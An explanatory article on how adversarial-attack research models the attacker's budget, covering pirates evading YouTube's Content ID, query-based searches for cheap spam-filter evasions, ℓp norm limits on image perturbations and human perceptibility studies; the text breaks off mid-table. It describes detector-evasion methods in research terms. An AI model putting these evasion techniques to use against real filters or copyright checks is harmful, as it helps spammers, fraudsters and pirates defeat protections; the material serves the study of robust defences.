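# How the cost of modifying inputs is modelled in adversarial attacks on images, text, networks and other data

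## What an attack budget is and what it assumes about the attacker

An adversarial attack changes an input so that a machine-learning system makes a mistake. A spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through. A malware author rearranges a program until the scanner classifies it as harmless, and a researcher makes changes too small to see in a photograph until an image classifier names the wrong object. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates early instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two teams independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks. Anyone who studies these attacks must set a limit on how much the attacker may change or spend, called the attack budget.

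In May 2025, more than 200,000 people watched a pirated copy of Disney's "Lilo & Stitch" remake on YouTube in the days after the film opened. YouTube's Content ID system recognises copyrighted videos and lets their owners block them. According to a New York Times story that also ran in the Oman Observer as *YouTube pirates cashing in on Hollywood’s Blockbusters*, pirates evade the system by mirroring the picture, cropping the frame or adding clips of ordinary people at the end. AdExchanger's *Why Advertisers Can’t Figure Out If They’re Monetizing Illicit Content On YouTube* describes live sports streams that zoom in and out, or blur and discolour, every five minutes or so, apparently for the same reason. YouTube responds that rights holders choose to leave up about 90% of the videos Content ID flags, though it closed the channels that had posted "Lilo & Stitch".

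A pirate who alters a film to get past a copyright check has to keep it watchable, and the work of altering it has to be worth the effort. Two hours of random noise would pass any copyright check, but nobody would watch it. The change doesn't have to be small or hidden, since viewers carry on watching even when they can see that the picture is mirrored. Most research on images has nevertheless used a different limit, a small maximum distance between the original and the altered version.

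### Basic terms

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) chose this broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because it depends on who supplied the input and why. Many papers use a narrower definition, which also requires the input to be close to an original that the model handles correctly. The difference between the original and the attacker's version is called the perturbation.

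A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without a threat model nobody can properly test a claim that a defence works. The attacker may want any error or one particular error; a malware author, for instance, only wants malicious code to pass as benign. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send it inputs, called queries, and see its outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle from cryptography.

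The attack budget belongs to the third part, what the attacker can do. It also shapes adversarial training, a defence in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and include them with the correct labels, so the model learns to resist attacks within the chosen budget. According to NIST, this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Three ways to write a budget

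Let x be the original input, y its correct label, x′ the attacker's version and f the model. The usual form in research on images is a distance constraint:

maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and ε (epsilon) is the budget. The distance is usually a norm of the perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. This attacker can make any change within ε without penalty but cannot exceed it.

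An older form looks for the cheapest change that works:

minimise cost(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ y

A cost function assigns a number to each possible modification. The first ones, for spam, assigned a cost to every changed word. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, observe that researchers largely replaced costs with mathematical distances once adversarial examples appeared in computer vision. Researchers continued to study attacks that minimise the change needed to cause an error, but often measured the change with a norm instead of a cost. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of attack methods, divides them into fixed-budget attacks, which seek the most confident error within ε, and minimum-norm attacks, which seek the smallest change that causes an error. Costs that are more than norms have also returned. *Robustness,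 Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assigns a cost to each permitted change to a website's features and uses a search algorithm to find the lowest-cost sequence of changes that produces a page the detector accepts.

Kireev and colleagues add what the attacker stands to gain:

attack only if f(x′) ≠ y and gain(x′) − cost(x, x′) ≥ τ

The attacker's utility is gain minus cost, and τ (tau) is the smallest utility that makes the attack worthwhile. If every altered version of x would bring the same gain, the condition reduces to cost(x, x′) ≤ gain(x) − τ, which is again a cost budget, but one whose size depends on the input. A fraudster can afford to spend more to get a $2,000 transaction past a detector than a $200 one.

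Under the three forms, an attacker can choose different attacks from the same set of options. Suppose a copyright matcher scores each upload between 0 and 1 and blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. A pirate has four ways to alter a film, with distance measured as the average change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the film | Distance | Match score | Cost | Income if it gets through | Income minus cost |
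|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight darkening | 0.04 | 0.70 | $1 | $300 | (blocked) |
| Noise computed from the matcher's internals | 0.03 | 0.05 | $200 | $300 | $100 |
| Careful re-edit | 0.25 | 0.30 | $40 | $240 | $200 |
| Mirrored picture | 0.40 | 0.40 | $1 | $50 | $49 |

An attacker with a distance constraint of ε = 0.05 can use only the darkening or the noise. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the match score, it is 0.36 for the darkening and 3.00 for the noise, so this attacker picks the noise. The minimum-cost attacker picks the mirrored picture, because the darkening costs the same but fails. With τ at $150, the profit-seeking attacker picks the re-edit, because no other option meets that margin.

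If the incomes halve, the re-edit earns $80 after costs, the mirrored picture earns $24, and the noise loses $50. The profit-seeker does not attack. The other two attackers attack as before, one of them at a loss, because neither formula includes a reason not to.

A utility condition needs figures that a defender may not have. Kireev and colleagues expect attackers to know their own costs and gains, but concede that defenders have to estimate them. They argue that a low estimate of the costs is enough, because a system that resists an attacker with those costs also resists one with higher costs. By the same reasoning, the defender needs a high estimate of the gains. But a defender who combines a low estimate of costs with a high estimate of gains may train against attacks that nobody could afford, and lose accuracy as a result.

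### What the limit is for

Researchers set budgets for at least four purposes, and a number that suits one of them can be useless for another.

One purpose of a budget is to keep the correct answer unchanged. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, "dog" is no longer a mistake. Carlini and colleagues explain that the usual definition assumes small changes do not alter the true class. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this assumption is also convenient, because an altered image inherits the label of its original and no one has to look at it again. Another way to protect the answer is to restrict what the image shows. The contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) let attackers submit any image that was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle. The model could abstain when unsure, but a single confident error was enough to break it. For data such as financial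 records, Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement that the answer stay the same. They count a change as a threat if it is feasible, affordable and gets the attacker what they wanted, whether or not the true label has changed.

Another purpose of an attack budget is to limit the attacker to changes a person wouldn't notice. This limit is hard to define for transaction records. Kireev and colleagues ask whether a change from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, or a change of device from an Android phone to an iPhone. People do look at images, but distance is a rather poor measure of what they see. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change but is, for most images, a large one in every ℓp norm. Kireev and colleagues suggest accounting for the risk of detection instead of forbidding detectable changes. The attacker estimates the chance of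 getting caught and subtracts the expected loss from the gain.

A budget may also represent the attacker's effort, but distance can be a misleading measure of it because smaller changes can take more effort. In the table above, the smallest change takes the most effort because somebody has to compute it, while the largest costs a dollar. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about road signs, where knocking a stop sign over takes less skill than altering it subtly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) lists computational effort separately from the limit on the perturbation, which seems right.

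Finally, a shared limit makes results comparable. If defenders claim robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, then under the rules of Carlini and colleagues an attack must stay under 1.5 in that norm to count as breaking the defence. An attack that is small only in ℓ∞ may be interesting, but the defenders never claimed to stop it. Schwinn and colleagues also give comparable evaluation as a reason for constraints, alongside practical limits such as staying undetected.

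A fixed ε should work best for comparing defences, but it has problems even there. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) examined how rankings of defended image classifiers change when ε moves away from the value that a standard leaderboard uses. On CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs, 17 defences shifted by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm. On the larger ImageNet collection, all ten models shifted by at least two places under the ℓ∞ norm. Rankings change because one model may resist small perturbations well but fail abruptly at larger ones, while another starts lower and declines slowly. Scionis and colleagues therefore estimate the smallest successful perturbation for each input and plot, for every ε, the share of inputs that would need a larger one. They then rank defences by how far each curve falls short of the best result that any model achieves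 at each ε. This removes the arbitrary choice of ε but doesn't settle whether distance is the right thing to measure.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues define five "action spaces", from the most restricted to the least. These differ in whether the attacker has to start from a given input and in what the finished input has to look like.

An attacker limited to an indistinguishable perturbation receives a random input from ordinary data and may change it only in ways a person could not detect. The standard example is a photograph with invisibly altered pixels.

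An attacker making a content-preserving perturbation also starts from a given input, but may change it in any way that preserves the content. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match works under this rule, like the film pirates on YouTube, and the audience wants the attacker to succeed. A nastier example is posting compromising pictures of a particular person, who must remain recognisable. The people who view those pictures neither help nor oppose the attacker.

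An attacker who needs a non-suspicious input has no original input to stay close to, and can make anything that a person would think is genuine. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a voicemail or television advertisement that sounds innocent but makes a voice assistant unlock a security system. They acknowledge that this example requires a person to be in the room listening and the assistant not to say aloud what it is about to do.

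A content-constrained input must carry a certain kind of content, but that content can take any form. For example, spam must deliver an advertisement, and malware must still run. Spammers who hide their text in pictures create those pictures from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

When the input is unconstrained, the attacker may present anything, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. Some of the fraud attempted against the identity-checking service ID.me comes close to this. NIST reports more than 80,000 attempts to fool the service's checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or showed the camera images and videos of someone else.

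For the most restricted of the five, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service under threat but were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". Subtlety often helps an attacker deny the attack or keep it going for longer. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change will make a visible one or start from a different input.

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker gets a random example and may add a perturbation with a norm of up to ε. They kept finding easier attacks in the scenarios that such papers gave as motivation. To evade a traffic camera, for example, a driver can coat the number plate with a clear spray meant to overexpose the photograph, which would also stop a human reviewer from reading the plate. An attacker might not need to change anything, since every classifier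 they surveyed made some errors on ordinary inputs, and the attacker could submit such inputs until one got through. Many defences against small perturbations had made this attack easier by raising the error rate on ordinary inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The leading defence had survived many attempts to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. It failed every time when they altered only the background, leaving each digit and its immediate surroundings alone. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six queries and with no knowledge of the model. Classifying handwritten digits is very different from what a deployed system does, but the experiment shows that protection within ε may be little evidence of protection against obvious changes outside it.

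Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, replied with a case for which they consider the restricted rules "entirely appropriate". Some ad blockers recognise advertisements by their appearance. These blockers run in the user's browser, so an advertising network can take them apart and has white-box access. The network needs to get a specific advertisement past the blocker without the user noticing any change, and it cannot keep trying new advertisements until the blocker misses one. The fixed starting point seems convincing to me, but the requirement of strict invisibility seems less so. A network would prefer a clean picture, but a faint grain would hardly stop an advertisement from selling.

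### Reasons other than security

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying adversarial examples. The first is security. The second is to find out how a system behaves at its worst, which random testing does poorly. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas a deliberate search may find one. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose worst-case behaviour is worth knowing even if no attacker would ever try to make it crash. The third is to measure the distance between machine and human abilities, since tiny changes that don't affect people's answers can reduce an accurate classifier to guessing. For the second and third aims, the budget has to preserve the correct answer and allow comparison, but it does not have to represent anyone's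 effort, so a small ε is a reasonable choice.

Carlini and colleagues also defend the use of small perturbations on security grounds. They accept that a model that resists small perturbations may not resist realistic attacks, but argue that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. This argument is plausible where a real attacker could make the same small changes, but weaker where the attacker has no access to the model's internals or cannot control individual pixels.

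Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this paper and the critique by Gilmer and colleagues, had helped to introduce the norm limit as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions mostly optimise the metric itself and seem not to carry over. Giving up the toy problem also has drawbacks. Schwinn and colleagues describe research on language models as having no standard constraint on the attacker, and *Position* (2025), a critique of the same research, argues that its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the small-perturbation problem, on which progress was already slow.

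## Spam: a price for every changed word

The first cost functions grew out of a contest between spammers and email filters. Many filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a weight according to how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of a message's words and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Spammers lowered the total by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. When developers changed the filters to catch these tricks, spammers found others.

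### A game between filter and spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this contest into a game. The spammer pays a cost for changing each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, and the total cost W(x, x′) is the sum over all the changes. A message that gets through brings a gain, ΔU. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the message below the threshold, and makes them only if

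W(x, x′) < ΔU

Otherwise the spammer sends the original. Dalvi and colleagues write that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. This is close to the utility condition that Kireev and colleagues proposed eighteen years later. The filter also has payoffs, gaining 1 for each correct decision and losing 1 for each spam message it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate email it blocks, depending on the experiment.

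Both players have complete information in this model, so the spammer knows every weight in the filter, and the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs and gain. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. Even with complete information, finding the lowest-cost way to disguise a message is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Rounding the weights makes a close approximation practical.

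The designer responds with a filter that takes disguises into account. For each incoming message, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages for which this one would be the cheapest disguise. If the sum is high enough, it blocks the message.

In one test, Dalvi and colleagues used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. They set the spammer's gain at 20, equal to the cost of 20 extra words, 200 extra characters or 20 synonyms. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when the cost of blocking a legitimate email was set at 10.

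| What the spammer may do | Price | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 94 | – |
| Add words | 1 per word | 481 | 93 |
| Add words | 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 1 per word | 408 | 164 |

The adjusted filter almost cancels the effect of added words, but under assumptions that strongly favour it. Its designer knows what each change costs the spammer, and the spammer chooses the best possible disguise against the old filter without suspecting that it has been replaced. A spammer who added even a few more words than necessary would depart from the model. The gain of 20 is also assumed rather than estimated from what spam earns. When every added word costs 1, this gain is equivalent to an ℓ0 budget of 20 words.

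### The ideal message and the cheapest evasion

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their spammer knows which features a message can have, but not the weights the filter gives them. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can send test messages to an account behind the filter to see which arrive.

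They measure cost from an ideal message xᵃ, the email that would make the best sales pitch if there were no filter:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the message that the spammer sends, xᵢᵃ is its value in the spammer's ideal message, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. If each feature records only whether a word is present, the total cost is the sum of aᵢ over the words added or removed. Lowd and Meek expect removing the product's name to cost more than removing most other words. They call the cost uniform when every aᵢ is 1.

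The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all the messages that the filter accepts, so it depends on both the filter and the spammer's cost for each change. Suppose the filter accepts any message that scores at or below a threshold, and the ideal message scores 3 points above it. Deleting the product name lowers the score by 4 and costs 5, while each innocent word added lowers it by 1 and costs 1. The lowest-cost way to evade the filter is to add three words, for a total of 3. If every change costs 1, the lowest-cost way is to delete the name, but the advertisement then no longer names the product.

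Wrong prices can also mislead the designer. If the designer halves the effect of innocent words, the spammer needs six of them, so deleting the name becomes cheaper and the minimal cost rises from 3 to 5. With uniform prices, the minimal cost stays at 1, and the designer would conclude that the change had no effect.

### How many test messages the spammer needs

A spammer who doesn't know the filter's weights has to find a low-cost evasion by testing messages against it. Lowd and Meek call a search efficient if the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the number of digits needed to describe the filter and the two starting messages. They study linear filters, which, like naive Bayes, add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold.

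For continuous features, such as the length of a message, the search starts with the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match the accepted one. When the filter's decision changes, the last feature altered must have some weight. The spammer adjusts that feature until the message is right at the threshold, then measures how far each of the other features has to move to change the decision again, which reveals their relative weights. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and the spammer can get as close to the minimal cost as desired with an efficient number of queries. The proof assumes that this feature can move as far as necessary, which may not be possible in a real email.

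With yes/no features, such as whether a word appears, the spammer can't keep increasing or decreasing the best one and has to combine several. Even finding out which features matter is difficult. A word with a tiny weight matters only if the other weights can add up to a total so close to the threshold that the word changes the classification. Deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete and at least as hard as the standard problem of choosing numbers from a list that sum exactly to a target.

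If every change costs the same, the spammer can find a low-cost evasion without solving that problem. The search starts from the accepted message and treats it as a heavily altered version of the ideal one. It undoes every change that isn't needed to get past the filter, then replaces pairs of changes with a single new one where it can. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice as many changes as the cheapest evasion. If an accepted message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful changes in the current message, and the search would have made the swap.

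This argument works by counting changes, so it requires every change to have the same cost. For filters based on which words are present, the factor-of-two guarantee therefore applies to a spammer who would delete the product name as readily as any other word. It doesn't cover the more realistic case that motivated the cost function, in which some words are more costly to change than others.

Lowd and Meek tested the search on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. The filters had almost 290,000 yes/no features. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which sets the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. Both blocked 10% of legitimate email in the test set, though some of that figure reflects inconsistent labelling. Each added or obfuscated word had a cost of 1, and the spammer chose from either 23,000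 dictionary words or the 1,000 English words most common in the training data.

| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |

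No evasion cost more than 1.5 times the minimum, and the guaranteed limit was 2 times. The number of queries varied far more, and one run against naive Bayes took about 6.5 million. These figures exclude runs in which the search found no single word that changed the filter's decision, which happened 16.3% of the time with naive Bayes and 27.6% with maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek think a spammer could usually solve this problem by starting from a different pair of messages.

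### Weighted norms

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the linear cost to a family of weighted norms:

A(x) = (Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is Lowd and Meek's cost. A weight of zero means the attacker doesn't care whether a feature changes, and an infinite weight means the feature must not change. For example, if a spam message exists only to deliver a link, removing the link should carry a large weight. The norms that researchers later used on photographs mostly omit these weights and treat every pixel alike.

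Nelson and colleagues also allowed for nonlinear filters, provided that either the blocked messages or the accepted ones form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Their methods search directly for a low-cost evasion, without reconstructing the whole filter.

Whether such a search is practical depends on p. Suppose the blocked set is convex and p is 1. The messages that cost at most C then form a diamond around the ideal message, and each corner differs from the ideal message in just one feature. If the filter blocks every corner, by convexity it also blocks the rest of the diamond, so the minimal cost is above C. If it accepts a corner, the minimal cost is at most C. The attacker raises or lowers C and tries again. With p = 2 the diamond becomes a ball, which has no corners to check, and the number of queries can grow exponentially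 with the number of features.

The choice of p makes a large difference even for a small filter with 100 features. Suppose an attacker initially knows the minimal cost only to within a factor of 1,000 and wants an evasion that costs at most twice the minimum. By the formulas of Nelson and colleagues, 800 queries are enough when p is 1, but any method needs at least 1.3 million in the worst case when p is 2. A defender who chose p = 2 for mathematical convenience could therefore believe that a filter was much harder to attack than it is. For spam, p = 1 seems the better choice, since the damage from altering two words in an email is roughly the sum of the damage from altering each.

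These results assume that the attacker can test any combination of feature values. In practice, each query must be an email, and Nelson and colleagues note that constructing one with the desired values is generally difficult. They present their searches as a way for analysts to find weaknesses, not as ready-made attacks.

### Substitutes, test messages and retrained filters

None of these models includes a method for measuring the prices. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) leaves the choice of distance to each application. It notes that work on spam often counts modified words, on the assumption that a heavily modified message conveys less of what the spammer wants to say. This assumption is reasonable as a general tendency, but it doesn't give the price of changing any particular word. Measuring that price would require sending different versions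 of an advertisement and comparing the sales.

Setting a cost for each word also fails to account for low-cost substitutes. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, note that a spammer can write "cash" for "money", or misspell "clearance" as "claerance", with little effect on the message. They group interchangeable words and calculate the cost from the lowest-cost substitution within each group. In simulations on the Enron email collection, evasion cost much less under this model than under the linear cost, and larger groups increased the difference. In the earlier example, if misspelling the product name cost only 1 and fooled the filter just as well as deleting it, the minimal cost would fall from 3 to 1. More generally, *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* proves that if the lowest-cost permitted change is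 enough to evade a detector, the minimal cost can't exceed the cost of that change, whatever kind of model the detector uses.

The cost a(x) doesn't include the test messages, or queries, that a spammer sends to the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied spammers who build one list of innocent words and add it to many messages. Against the maximum entropy filter, getting half of the blocked spam through took 149 added words with no queries, 20 words after about 4,300 queries, or 9 words after about 69,000. Cutting the list from 20 words to 9 takes nearly 65,000 more queries. That is less than one query per 150 emails for a campaign of 10 million emails, but about 65 queries per account for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Li and Vorobeychik account for both queries and changes to the message by setting a separate limit on each, although a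 real spammer could use more queries to make fewer changes, or the reverse.

The filter may also change while the spammer is working. Lowd and Meek found that with the strongest word lists, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less. After they retrained the filters on examples of the attack, naive Bayes blocked slightly more of the attacked spam than it had blocked before the attack, and maximum entropy blocked almost as much. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that developers can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words. Li and Vorobeychik are less optimistic, because evasion tends to be quick while retraining requires people to label many new messages.

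Dalvi and colleagues simulated a contest in which both sides kept adapting, and it never settled. Once spammers had used the best innocent words heavily, the retrained filter treated those words as signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them. The words looked innocent again in the next round of training, and the spammers went back to them. The simulated spammer was given each new list of words, whereas a real one would have to send another round of test messages to get it.

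## Photographs: a limit on how far each pixel may move

A digital photograph stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. In the most common test of an image classifier, the attacker may change every number in the picture, but none by more than 8/255, about 3% of the full range. A value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. Changes within the limit carry no penalty, whether they fall on a face or on a patch of sky, unlike the spammer's, which are penalised for each word.

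### Where 8/255 came from

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image, measured in straight-line (ℓ2) distance, that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They were trying to understand how networks work and did not have a particular attacker in mind.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for limiting the largest change to any single value instead. An ordinary image file rounds each value to the nearest 1/255, so smaller differences disappear when a camera saves the picture. A sensible classifier should therefore ignore a perturbation made up entirely of changes that small. They also explained why classifiers don't. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every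 value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score changes by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Each change is tiny, but all of them push the score the same way. With 3,072 values, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by 9.6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.2. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same attack to work.

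Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), set the limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and others adopted it. The paper's attack, projected gradient descent, takes a series of small steps that each increase the model's loss. After every step, it moves any value beyond the limit back to it. Madry and colleagues also used the attack for adversarial training. Their main CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87% of ordinary test pictures and 46% of pictures attacked with full knowledge of the network.

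RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same limit. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, when the best ordinary models classified nearly every unaltered picture correctly. They predicted from how accuracy grew with more data and computing that it would level off at about 90%. In early 2025, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, by Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, described progress on the leaderboard as having plateaued in recent years.

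Undefended networks fail at limits far below 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, attacked a network that named the right species in 74% of bird photographs. With a limit of 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, its accuracy fell to 0.15%. An attacker with white-box access to such a network can succeed with changes too small to see. The 8/255 limit matters mainly for models with defences and for attackers who can't see inside the model.

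### One change measured by four norms

A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so it has 3,072 values. For a perturbation δ and any p of at least 1, the norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit, ℓ∞, only the largest change counts. The ℓ0 norm, which is the number of changed values, doesn't come from this formula. The table shows all four norms for three changes. In the last row, the picture is black on the left and white on the right, and the edge between the halves moves one pixel to the right.

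| Change to the picture | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One value moves from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A black-and-white edge moves by one pixel | 96 | 96 | 9.8 | 1 |

The single altered value is 32 times as large as the faint noise under the ℓ∞ norm, just over half as large under the ℓ2 norm, and about a hundredth as large under the ℓ1 norm. The choice of norm therefore determines what kind of attacker is modelled. An attacker limited by ℓ∞ adds faint noise to the whole image, while one limited by ℓ0 makes large changes to a few pixels. RobustBench's ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows the attacker to change every value by 2.3/255 or a single value by half its range.

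The ℓ2 norm also depends on the size of the picture. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 12.2 instead of 1.74, so an ℓ2 budget that suits small pictures would be very strict for larger ones. The ℓ∞ norm conveniently stays at 8/255 at any size, although the same noise may not be equally visible at both sizes.

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but lets the attacker choose how to spread it. With a budget of 20, an attacker could move 20 values across their whole range or 1,275 values by 4/255 each. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) investigated whether attackers need large changes to individual values, which tend to show up as bright specks. They kept the total budget but also capped the change to any one value. For one attack on an ImageNet classifier, a cap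 of 4/255 reduced the success rate only from 89% to 85%. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, attacks with caps of 32/255 or tighter kept a median of 97% of their original success, while the median size of the largest change fell by 80%.

The attack has to account for the cap from the start. Shirian and colleagues found that running an attack without the cap and trimming the result afterwards reduced its success rate by up to 88 percentage points more than enforcing the cap throughout. Testing a new restriction by applying it to old adversarial examples could therefore greatly exaggerate the protection it gives. The right cap also varied between attacks and models, particularly for models with adversarial training, so no single value would make all ℓ1 attacks equally hard to notice.

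### Close in distance, different in meaning

The moving edge in the table is a simple case of the one-pixel shift that Gilmer and colleagues described, and its ℓ∞ norm is 32 times the usual limit. Its ℓ1 norm is almost the same as that of the faint noise, so a limit on total change would barely distinguish the two. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), argued that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

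The opposite error is a perturbation that is small by the norm but changes what the picture shows. Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rose hip, the fruit of a rose, altered in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ norm of 240/255. The rose hip is still recognisable after random noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change turns the picture into something else. Any ℓ∞ limit ε loose enough to include the blur also includes the fourth change, for which "rose hip" would be the wrong answer. A limit tight enough to exclude the fourth change also excludes the blur, which a classifier should be able to handle.

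A limit of 240/255 is far looser than anyone uses in practice, but the problem also arises with ordinary limits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered handwritten digits within the limits that defended models were supposed to withstand. Human labellers read some of the results as different digits, but the models still gave the original answer because they had been trained to resist small changes. In some cases there was a mathematical proof that the model's answer would not change, which meant it was certain to be wrong on the altered image.

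Bartoldson and colleagues found something similar at 8/255. They showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the pictures no longer matched their labels after the attack. This isn't very surprising, since a cat and a dog can look almost the same at 32 by 32 pixels. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the leaderboard only by giving some answers that people consider wrong.

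### Whether people notice

Many papers call perturbations of this size imperceptible without testing this on people. Three studies did test it, and their results at 8/255 range from 27% to more than 80%.

Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people through the online service Prolific. Each person first saw an unaltered picture beside one altered at 8/255, then another such pair at 1/255, to show how subtle the changes could be. They then judged ten bird photographs in five versions each, one unaltered and the others altered at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. People nearly always missed the faintest changes. A majority spotted those at 4/255, and over 80% spotted those at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that perturbations at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks.

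Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, studied adding noise to photographs of faces. The noise is meant to protect the photograph's owner by stopping others from training an image generator to imitate the face. Twenty-six volunteers saw the original and the altered photograph side by side and said which was altered, or that the two were the same. They were right 35% of the time with a limit of 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

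In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures in random order and asked them to label each one as altered or unaltered. People identified 27.4% of the altered pictures when the pixel limit was 8/255 and 42% when it was 16/255.

| Study | What people saw | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
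|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Bird photographs, one per question | over 50% | over 80% | – |
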